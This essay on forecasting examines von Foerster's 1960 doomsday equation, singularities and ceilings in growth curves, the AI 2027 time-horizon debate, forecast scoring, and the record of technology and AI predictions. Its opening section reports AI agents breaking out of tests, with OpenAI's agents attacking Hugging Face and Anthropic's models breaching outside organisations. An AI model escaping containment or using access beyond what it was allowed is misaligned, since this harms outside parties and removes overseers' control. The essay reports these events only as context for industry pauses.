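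That summer both leading companies stopped some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached outside organisations during tests, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI began a broader pause of its most capable models. Reuters reported that month that the company had dropped a release planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

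On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. He said even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He did not ask anyone to halt training, and he insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reported that Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

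Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly controlled agents might do. These are reasons to want a slowdown, but they don't show that one is possible, so they don't answer his own argument from January. His proposal does, however, treat the obstacle he had described, the lack of any way to check on competitors, as something people could fix.

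How much that would help depends on what the competitors want. Suppose a company values a world where everyone slows at 4, one where everyone races at 2, and being the only one to slow at 0. If racing alone is worth 3, the company prefers to slow as long as the others do. Let *q* be the chance that they will. Slowing is worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so slowing is better when *q* is above two thirds. With these values, a general belief that the race is unstoppable makes it so, as with Merton's bank, and evaluators who can confirm that others have slowed may end the race. If racing alone is worth 5, racing is better whatever the others do, so trust won't help and only penalties would.

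Public statements of support aren't enough to tell which of these cases is real, because a company can agree in public without giving anything up. In March 2023, thousands of people including Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest training runs. No leading company announced one, and Musk launched his own AI company that year. The promise to admit evaluators is better evidence, because outsiders might then catch a company breaking its word. The pauses are stronger evidence still, because they cost money. But each company was dealing with its own failures, and neither had to trust a competitor in order to pause. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some readers took the essay for marketing.

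Governments were less willing to slow down. President Trump refused, and Chinese state media described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. At the end of September, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. Government opposition matters for the companies' plan because Amodei said that some kinds of coordination between the companies are legally difficult and would need government support, according to The Indian Express.

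Dafoe's theory predicts roughly this pattern, with companies willing to slow down together, governments afraid of losing to each other, and only short pauses. Someone who thinks people can control the pace would also have expected early attempts to look like this, so the events of 2026 don't settle which view is right. Those events do refute the claim that a leading company can't stop its own training. They also show that people can change the timing by weeks, far less than the year or two Amodei wanted. They provide almost no evidence about whether AGI will arrive at all, because nobody with the power to prevent it was trying to.

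In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November sequel that turned to legislation, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how people build AI and how societies govern it. A forecaster's single probability of catastrophe therefore includes a guess about what companies and governments will do. Two people who agree completely about the technology can give very different probabilities if only one of them expects a slowdown.

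## How an equation can contain its own endpoint

A forecaster can also assume an endpoint unintentionally, by choosing an equation that has one built in. Some growth equations become infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity, and others level off at a ceiling. The data determine the date or the height of the ceiling, but the choice of equation guarantees that there will be one. The clearest example is the population equation of 1960, whose date was 13 November 2026.

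### The equation of 1960

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts with an imaginary population in paradise, where growth depends only on how often individuals have offspring and how long they live. If yearly births minus deaths per head is a constant *a*, the population *N* grows by *aN* a year. This is exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time.

Real populations get crowded, so biologists usually let *a* fall as *N* rises. The result is a logistic curve, which flattens at a ceiling and fits fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people may be different because they communicate. They can form coalitions until the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better. So the authors let growth per head rise with population:

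*a* = *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*)

If *k* is 1, a population twice as large grows twice as fast per head, and d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*². The inverse of the population, 1/*N*, then falls by the same amount every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount every year reaches zero at a definite date, and when 1/*N* reaches zero, *N* is infinite. For other values of *k* the solution is

*N* = *K*/(*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

where *t*₀ is the date of infinity. Every curve of this form with a positive *k* has such a date, so population data could make it earlier or later but couldn't remove it.

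The authors fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They got *t*₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, *K* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and *k* = 0.990, and the estimates typically missed the curve by about 7 percent. On this curve, each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would take 34 years, the one after it 17 and the one after that 8, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the end of 2026. (The paper prints the fraction as 0.445, but its own formula, 1 − 2^(−1/*k*), gives 0.503. The slip doesn't affect the date.)

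### What the margin of error left out

The ±5.50 years measures how far *t*₀ would typically shift if the estimates had scattered differently around a curve of the same form. It assumes that the form is right. Suppose a boy grows 6 centimetres a year between the ages of four and ten, and is 140 centimetres tall at ten. A straight line through his measurements puts him at three metres shortly before he turns thirty-seven, perhaps give or take a year. That margin doesn't account for the chance that boys stop growing. Likewise, anyone in 1960 who wanted to estimate the chance that the equation would stop working needed evidence about births and deaths, which the 24 totals couldn't provide.

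The authors defended their confidence by pointing out that they were extrapolating only 4 percent beyond their last observation. That is true in years, but the extrapolation was very long in terms of population, because their curve doubles about five times in the two thousand years of data and another three times between 1958 and 2020.

They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These figures assume that the same curve held throughout. Yakovenko (2025) refitted the curve to modern estimates in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* and found that it fits only the period from 1700 to 2000, with a singularity in 2030. A much slower curve, with a singularity in 3130, fits the earlier centuries, so a statistician in Elizabeth's time who had those estimates would have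 been off by about 1,100 years.

Even for the centuries the curve fits, the data don't determine the date very precisely. Yakovenko describes an earlier test by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050. The corresponding exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all close enough to 1 to be compatible with the simple law. So a small change in the exponent can move doomsday by a decade, which is more than the published margin.

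### Thirty good years

The table compares the fitted curve with the United Nations' current estimates.

| Year | Curve (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Error of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | More than three times too high |

For three decades, the world had more people than the doomsday equation predicted. In a 1987 letter to *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", Umpleby pointed out that population was ahead of the prediction. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

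The equation's failure shows up earlier in the growth rate than in the total population. On the curve, growth per head is *k* divided by the years remaining, which gives 1.9 percent in 1975 and 2.7 percent in 1990. The real rate was about 1.9 percent in 1975 but only 1.8 percent in 1990. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, it had peaked in 1963, at about 2.3 percent. Fast growth had put the population ahead of the curve, and it took nearly twenty years of slower growth for the curve to catch up. This is probably why writers disagree about when the equation failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s, while most accounts say 1993.

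The equation's reputation for beating the experts is partly deserved. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports on an October essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that conventional projections were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s and that hyperbolic growth did better. Over a longer period, however, the demographers did well. In 1958 the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, which was closer to the actual population than the curve was. It made this projection by adding up births and deaths by age group, a method that does not predict an infinite population at any date.

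### The demographers' objections

Letters to *Science* called the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and its authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusion, according to SciTechDaily (2026). One objection, which The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) repeats, was that the population can't double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. This is true, but the curve's doubling time doesn't fall to nine months until about May 2025, when the predicted population is some 120 billion. The objection therefore rules out an infinite population, but not the curve's predictions for nearly all the years before it.

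A stronger objection concerns where growth comes from. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026) that the population boom happened because fewer children died, and that specialists already knew this in 1960. In the early 1960s there were about 35 births a year for every thousand people, so even if nobody had died, growth couldn't have exceeded 3.5 percent a year unless the birth rate rose. The equation's growth rate passes 3.5 percent in the late 1990s. This problem could be found without foreseeing the contraceptive pill, by separating growth into births and deaths and asking how much each could change.

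The demographer Harold Dorn was more dismissive, predicting in *Science* in 1962 that the equation would prove unreliable in record time, as The Week reports. Von Foerster and his colleagues replied that April with their article on projections and forecasts. Dorn had judged the equation as a forecast, but later events can't refute it as a projection. His own prediction was half right. Growth per head peaked in 1963, but population totals took three decades to show that the equation failed as a forecast.

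### Did the warning defeat itself?

Along with their forecasts, von Foerster and his colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a way for society to hold its population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The historian Alan MacEachern, in the article that SciTechDaily reprinted, says the forecasts went wrong because the world began to do what von Foerster's group had recommended.

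The evidence that the warning caused the decline is weak. Growth began to slow only three years after the paper came out, which is very little time for an article to change how many children people have on every continent. Spears told Popular Science that birth rates have been falling essentially everywhere for decades, and would probably have fallen without coercive measures such as China's one-child policy and India's forced sterilisations. Brazil's government never adopted a programme to reduce births, yet the average number of children per woman there fell from about six in 1960 to below two. Fear of overpopulation did lead to more funding for family planning in many poorer countries, which may have sped up the decline in some of them. But the paper contributed only a small part of that fear, and Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) reached far more people.

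According to Nautilus, Birchenall thinks von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own time for permanent ones. He adds that someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated from the Neolithic trend would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Both comments are consistent with Popper's view of trends. Neither explains how someone in 1960 could have told that this trend was about to end, and the arithmetic of births and deaths is a better guide to that.

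UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) repeats the common mistake of saying that the model assumed exponential growth. If population had grown exponentially from the curve's 1960 value, at the curve's growth rate for that year, it would have reached about 7.5 billion in November 2026, compared with a true figure of around 8.3 billion. The model's error was to assume that the growth rate itself would keep rising.

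Birchenall ended his essay with a joke doomsday of his own, in which the world's population shrinks as Japan's does, by 0.77 percent a year, and reaches zero on 5 May 3108. A steady decline at that rate would leave nearly two million people on that date, so his calculation must include some further assumption. An exponential decline never reaches zero, so any end date has to come from an added assumption.

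### Moving the date

Some researchers kept the equation and changed the date. *Hominid evolution* (2010) used a later singularity and reported that no significant deviation from the formula was yet clearly observable. By then the 1960 version predicted about 11 billion people, and there were 7 billion. When the 1960 version's date arrived, Yakovenko organised the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* in Vienna, whose topics included "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time". Forecasters can reasonably refit a curve to new data, but they should count the old date as a miss.

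Others have looked for the point where von Foerster's law stops applying. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the law from a more general equation, in which growth per head is proportional to e^(*Ky*), where *y* is the population and *K* measures the strength of the feedback. When *Ky* is small, e^(*Ky*) is nearly 1 + *Ky*, and this approximation leads to the hyperbola. Near the singularity *Ky* is no longer small, so the approximation fails just where the law predicts an infinite population. But the full equation also reaches infinity, and does so sooner, because e^(*Ky*) is always larger than 1 + *Ky*. It keeps the false assumption that growth per head goes on rising with population.

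### Shrinking doubling times and AI 2027

The same feature can hide in a forecast that never mentions infinity. Suppose a quantity takes a time *d* to double, and each further doubling takes a fraction *r* less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is

*d* + *d*(1 − *r*) + *d*(1 − *r*)² + … = *d*/*r*

If the first doubling takes 4 months and *r* is 10 percent, infinitely many doublings take 40 months. The starting level doesn't appear in the formula, so quantities that start at one and at a million reach infinity on the same date. If *r* is zero, growth is exponential and the quantity never reaches infinity. The result depends almost entirely on *r*, which is small and hard to measure because after one or two doublings a 10 percent change is easy to confuse with noise.

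In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. One of the forecasts behind it extrapolated the time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The forecasters gave substantial weight to exponential growth and about as much to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last.

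In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal published a long examination of these models. His main objection to the superexponential curve was that it becomes infinite within a few years whatever the present state of AI. He showed that even a starting horizon of a tiny fraction of a second hardly postponed the result. This follows from the formula. With a first doubling of 4 months and *r* = 10 percent, a model with a horizon of one hour needs 22 months to reach one working month (about 167 hours), and a model with a horizon of one second needs 35. So a machine 3,600 times less capable by this measure is only 13 months behind, whereas with a fixed doubling time it would be nearly four years behind. Titotal also complained that the forecasters had chosen the curve's shape without fitting it to past data, and he found places where their code didn't match their description of it.

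Eli Lifland, who worked on the forecast, acknowledged and corrected some of the specific errors, but he and Kokotajlo defended superexponential growth. One of their arguments follows from the definition of a 50 percent time horizon. A machine that succeeds more than half the time on tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so if people ever build one, the horizon will become infinite at some date. An infinite horizon therefore isn't absurd in the way an infinite population is. They also argued that long tasks differ from one another less than short ones do. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year project, while going from one hour to two might require learning to plan.

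These are good arguments that doubling times might shrink, but they don't establish that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, or that the shrinking has already begun. The first argument is equally consistent with a horizon that doubles every seven months for twenty years and then jumps. Titotal's objection to the date therefore still holds, although the authors' reply does rebut the claim that an infinite horizon is impossible.

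In December 2025, the group replaced the model with one that put the full automation of coding several years later, mostly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The new model linked the time horizon to "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and let anyone change how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. If each doubling is easier, the horizon still becomes infinite, but at a certain amount of effective compute instead of on a certain date. The date then depends on how fast companies can add chips and improve algorithms, which people can measure and debate.

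In "Q1 2026 Timelines Update", published in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead gave a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. In the simple formula, that half-month range shifts the date at which the curve reaches infinity by five months if *r* is 10 percent. Lowering *r* from 10 to 8 percent delays the date by ten months or more. People can check *AI 2027*'s predictions for particular years separately, but accurate predictions for those years wouldn't show that the curve is right, since von Foerster's equation was also close for thirty years.

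### Equations with a ceiling

A forecaster who expects progress to level off can make the same mistake in the other direction. Yakovenko writes the logistic equation and its accelerating opposite side by side, and they differ by one sign. In simplified form:

growth per head = (1/*T*)(1 − *N*/*M*) for the logistic curve

growth per head = (1/*T*)(1 + *N*/*M*) for the curve with a singularity

In the first equation, *M* is the ceiling, at which growth stops. In the second, *M* is the size at which growth per head has doubled. While *N* is much smaller than *M*, the last term is close to zero in both, and both curves look exponential. When *N* reaches 5 percent of its ceiling, a logistic curve is 5 percent below the exponential it first followed. That gap is too small to detect in data that scatter by 7 percent, as the 1960 estimates did. Nobody could tell from such data whether the ceiling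 was twenty times the present level, two hundred times, or didn't exist.

In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and his colleague Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the population of the United States. It was at least as accurate as von Foerster's later equation for world population. It predicted 148.7 million people for 1950, and the census counted 150.7 million. But the curve had a ceiling of 197 million, which the country passed in the late 1960s, and the population is now more than 340 million. Pearl's curve for the whole world, from the mid-1920s, had a ceiling of about 2 billion, a population the world reached in 1927, according to Popular Science.

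Pearl and von Foerster made opposite assumptions about how crowding affects growth, yet both men's predictions stayed close for about thirty years. Accurate predictions over the middle of a curve are therefore weak evidence about its end. Modis's forecasts of transistor counts and internet use failed in the same way as Pearl's, because he also inferred a ceiling from data that hadn't reached it.

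Yakovenko's replacement for the hyperbola has a peak built in. The old formula divides a constant by *t*ₛ − *t*, the time left until the singularity at *t*ₛ, while his divides it by √((*t*ₛ − *t*)² + *τ*²). This square root never reaches zero, so the population stays finite. But it is smallest at *t*ₛ, so the population must peak exactly when the old curve would have become infinite. With his fitted values, the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030, then declines in a mirror image of its rise. The formula fits the slowdown since 2000 well, but nothing about the causes of that slowdown makes the peak fall on the date of the abandoned singularity. The United Nations, which works from births and deaths, expects the population to grow until the mid-2080s and peak at about 10.3 billion, according to IBTimes UK. The world's population already seems to be slightly above Yakovenko's maximum, although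 he used World Bank figures, which run a little lower than the UN's.

An author can also put the ceiling into the equation openly. Dagens PS's *Forskare* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a study by the physicists Alessio Zaccone and Kostya Trachenko in which the world's population halves by about 2064. They got this by assuming that the number of people the earth can support suddenly drops to 2 billion, for example after a nuclear winter. Zaccone correctly called the result a mathematical scenario, not a forecast, but the headline said the world's population could halve by 2064.

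In AI, ceilings often come from the test used to measure progress. A score out of 100 has to level off at 100, so an S-shaped curve fitted to such scores doesn't show where the technology itself will stop improving. To locate a real ceiling, a forecaster needs to identify what causes it, such as the voltage limit that stopped processor clock speeds from rising.

### Ten thousand years of growth

Economists have asked whether output, as well as population, has grown hyperbolically over the very long run. If it has, explosive growth in this century would continue an old pattern. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that world output from the year 1 to 1973 follows a curve of the form *C*/(*t*₀ − *t*)², which quadruples each time the time left before *t*₀ halves. Output would follow such a curve if population rose hyperbolically and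 output per head rose in proportion to population. But the series ends in 1973, so it excludes the later decades, which don't fit the curve.

Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in "Population Growth and Technological Change" (1993). He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone can use any invention, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. He also assumed, following Malthus, that before modern times better technology increased the population but not average income. Population then grows at a percentage rate proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's equation with *k* = 1.

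Kremer tested this with regions that lost contact with one another when the ice sheets melted and the seas rose, about twelve thousand years ago. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have been ahead when Europeans reconnected them. As he expected, Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This evidence doesn't depend on guesses about ancient population totals. But there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

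Kremer's model also explains why the pattern stopped. The loop depends on extra output turning into extra people. Kremer allowed population growth to slow once incomes were high, as it has in nearly every rich country, and with that change his model no longer leads to an infinite population.

In "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes" (2000), Robin Hanson described the same history without a singularity. He divided it into three periods of ordinary exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, each about a hundred times faster than the one before. A hyperbola would fit three such periods tolerably well, but growth within each period has a fixed doubling time. Hanson suggested, weakly in his own words, that another mode might begin within a century and double the economy in days, which would be extremely fast but still finite. His estimate of its speed rests on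 only two earlier transitions, and his model includes no cause for a third.

David Roodman of Open Philanthropy added chance to the hyperbolic model in "Modeling the Human Trajectory" (2020). Random shocks, such as plagues or lucky inventions, affect growth in each period and carry over into the next, so the model produces a range of dates for infinity. Fitted to output since 10,000 BCE, it gave a median of 2047. Roodman noted that growth in recent decades had been surprisingly slow by the model's standards. He didn't believe output would become infinite, and took the result as a sign that the economy may be unstable and could collapse as well as explode. His range is more realistic than von Foerster's ±5.50 years because it accounts for bad luck. But it doesn't account for the chance that growth has stopped following this kind of equation, and the slow recent decades are some evidence that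 it has.

All of these curves depend on population figures for periods when nobody took a census. Ben Garfinkel concluded in "Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?" (2020) that many of the estimates for ancient population are little better than guesses. The 1960 equation gives about 95 million people for the year 1, while modern estimates range from about 170 million to 400 million. With errors that large, the data can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly for ten thousand years or stayed slow and uneven until a single jump around the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel thought the second reading was at least as plausible. If he is right, there has been only one great acceleration, its causes are still disputed, and it gives little reason to expect another at the date an equation predicts.

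This criticism applies to the extrapolation and leaves Kremer's mechanism mostly intact. In a 2019 essay he describes as very speculative, Scott Alexander retells von Foerster's story and argues that the loop broke around 1960, when greater wealth stopped producing more people (SSC Podcast, 2019). Machines that can do research might restore the loop, because a richer economy could then build more researchers even if people had fewer children. Whether this would accelerate growth depends on how much each additional machine adds to what the others discover, which can't be determined from estimates of the population in the year 1.

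## How forecasts are tested, and what the record shows

Von Foerster's equation fitted two thousand years of population data and stayed close for another thirty years, then failed badly. A good fit therefore isn't enough to show that a method can forecast. A better test is to predict results that weren't used to build the method and count the errors.

A scientific forecast has an outcome that independent observers could agree on, a date for checking it, and a probability. It also needs a simple baseline for comparison, such as "nothing will change" or "the recent trend will continue", because predicting something obvious takes no skill. The method for scoring the result has to be chosen beforehand. "AI will transform medicine" has none of these. "There is a 30 percent chance that by the end of 2030 US regulators approve a drug whose molecule a machine designed" has an outcome, a date, and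 a probability, though people would still have to agree on what counts as designing.

### Scoring a probability

In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score for weather forecasts. Let *p* be the probability that the forecaster gave, from 0 to 1, and let the outcome be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In the form most people use today, the Brier score is

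(*p* − outcome)²

averaged over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose one forecaster is certain that a machine will pass an agreed test of general intelligence by the end of 2030, and another puts the probability at 60 percent.

| Forecast | Score if a machine passes by 2030 | Score if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
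| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The certain forecaster scores 0.16 better than the one who said 60 percent if the machine arrives, and 0.64 worse if it doesn't. If events of this kind happen with frequency *q*, the certain forecaster's average score is 1 − *q* and the other's is 0.36 − 0.2*q*, which are equal when *q* is 0.8. So claiming certainty scores better than saying 60 percent only if such claims come true more than 80 percent of the time.

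Exaggerating doesn't help either. The average score for saying *p* about events that happen with frequency *q* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by saying what they believe. Some researchers prefer a logarithmic score, which gives a failed forecast of 100 percent an infinite penalty that no later success can make up for.

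A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, and the same holds for her other probabilities. Calibration alone isn't very useful. If it rains on 60 days out of 200, someone who says 30 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21. Suppose another forecaster says 90 percent on 50 of those days, 45 of which are rainy, and 10 percent on the other 150, 15 of which are rainy. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she gets a better score, 0.09, because she can tell wet days from dry ones.

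Testing calibration also takes many forecasts. If events that someone gives a 60 percent chance really have a 50 percent chance, it takes about a hundred such forecasts to clearly distinguish the error from luck.

### Experts with one big idea

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasts and published it as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts did only slightly better than someone who gave each answer a probability of one third, and worse than statistical rules that extrapolated from recent data.

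Tetlock also used a questionnaire to sort the experts by how they thought, with labels borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things by one big idea, while foxes draw on many ideas and readily admit exceptions. The foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own fields, where they knew enough to explain away contrary evidence. An expert's optimism or pessimism mattered much less.

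Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and Modis's rule that all growth levels off are each one big idea. Tetlock's result is a reason to distrust confident predictions based on either. It doesn't show that either idea is false, since hedgehogs sometimes foresee a dramatic change that foxes miss. His questions were also about politics over a few years, when things often stay as they are, which favours people who avoid bold predictions.

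Later work has partly superseded Tetlock's finding that experts barely beat chance. In forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, he and his colleagues found people who were accurate year after year, and called the top 2 percent "superforecasters". But most of the questions were settled within a year, so the tournaments provide little evidence about forecasts for 2045.

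### Hindcasts of technology costs

Researchers can test a forecasting method without waiting decades by using a hindcast. For example, they give the method only data up to 1975, then compare its forecast for 1985 with what happened.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested how well six proposed laws forecast the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using between 10 and 39 years of data for each. Under a generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. A law combining the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that it was left out of the final comparison.

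Moore's law and Wright's law forecast almost equally well because, as Nagy and colleagues found, production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by 20 percent every three years, and the two laws give the same forecast. These industries kept expanding, so the success of Moore's law can't show whether progress depends on time alone, as that law implies when read literally, or on people continuing to build things, as Wright's law implies.

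The two laws' errors also usually have the same sign and similar size, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), so a forecaster who gets the same answer from both doesn't have two independent pieces of evidence.

Forecast errors grow quickly the further ahead people predict. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11, so the top of the range was almost thirty times the bottom, compared with four times for 2020.

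Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this growth. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk that takes one step a year. The average step is the trend, and each actual step differs from it by a random amount whose typical size is *K*. These shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the next forecast starts from a worse position. If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the average squared error, in units of *K*², is

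(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first *τ* comes from the shocks that accumulate along the way. The *τ*²/*m* comes from having misjudged the trend slightly, a mistake that does more damage every year but shrinks with more data. The fraction in front comes from having to estimate *K* as well. If *K* is 0.1, so that costs typically stray from the trend by about 10 percent in a year, the formula gives these errors:

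| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 yearly changes | Typical error with 30 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 1.1 |
| 10 | Factor of 2.2 | Factor of 1.5 |
| 20 | Factor of 4.1 | Factor of 1.8 |

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 hindcasts up to twenty years ahead. The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon much as predicted but were about twice the predicted size, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Once they allowed for that, the formula matched the errors well. Beyond about eleven years there was some sign of bias, with real progress slightly slower than forecast.

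Von Foerster's margin of ±5.50 years assumed that his equation was right. Farmer and Lafond's margin includes the errors from trends that broke, as some of their 53 did, but it still relies on some hindsight. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. One of these was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave it out, and American experts underestimated nuclear costs by roughly a factor of three for several decades. The margin therefore applies to technologies that will improve, but whether a technology will improve is part of what a forecaster wants to know.

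Part of their own forecast can now be checked. Solar modules cost 82 cents a watt in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond expected the price to keep falling by about 10 percent a year, with a 5 percent chance that it would be no lower in 2030. For 2024, their formula gives a middle estimate of 27 cents and a 95 percent range from about 6 cents to $1.28. Late that year, Chinese factories sold modules for roughly 10 cents a watt, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 money. The price fell faster than the trend but stayed inside the range, which also included prices well above the 2013 level.

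Predicting which new inventions will matter seems harder than extending a cost curve. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges the technology forecasts in MIT's *Technology Review* to be poor. It suggests that the magazine paid too much attention to scientific advances, and that watching components that have improved rapidly for decades, such as computer chips, might work better.

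### What became of older AI predictions

Predicted dates for human-level AI have a much weaker record than cost curves. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) assembled 95 predictions in *How We're Predicting AI* and found that the predictions contradicted one another considerably. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

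The comparison of experts with non-experts that critics of AI forecasting have often repeated rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to how Armstrong and Sotala had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the main clue was that the public dataset didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. The correction removes the evidence that experts forecast AI no better than anyone else, but it doesn't show that they forecast it well.

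Turning old remarks into data also took judgement. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong explains that he had to decide whether "during this century" meant a range or an end date. He included his own 2007 prediction, which put AI in 2207, and classed himself as a non-expert. AI Impacts later cleaned the data for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, removing duplicates and a few surveys that had each been counted as a single prediction. In one of those surveys, from 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie questioned 67 computer scientists, and most seem not to have expected human-level AI by 2014. People who announce dates publicly are apparently more optimistic than colleagues who give one only when asked, so a collection of public predictions makes the field look more optimistic than it was.

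AI Impacts concluded in 2015 that people probably don't predict human-level AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, which is a popular explanation for the short dates. If they did, a seventy-year-old should expect it within about ten years and a thirty-year-old within about fifty. *AI timeline predictions* describes an earlier test that compared predicted dates with life expectancy. The method was crude because it assumed that everyone dies at 80, or immediately if they are already older. People may instead prefer dates about twenty years away because they are soon enough to be interesting but too distant for a wrong prediction to embarrass the person who made it.

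Sceptics have made bad forecasts too. In a talk about this work, Armstrong said the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference had expected something near general intelligence from a few months' work, while the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed nine years later that AI had almost reached its limit. Armstrong exaggerates the first case slightly, because the organisers' proposal predicted only a significant advance on at least one problem in a summer. Dreyfus was right that the methods of his day would disappoint, but computers later did many things he had thought they couldn't.

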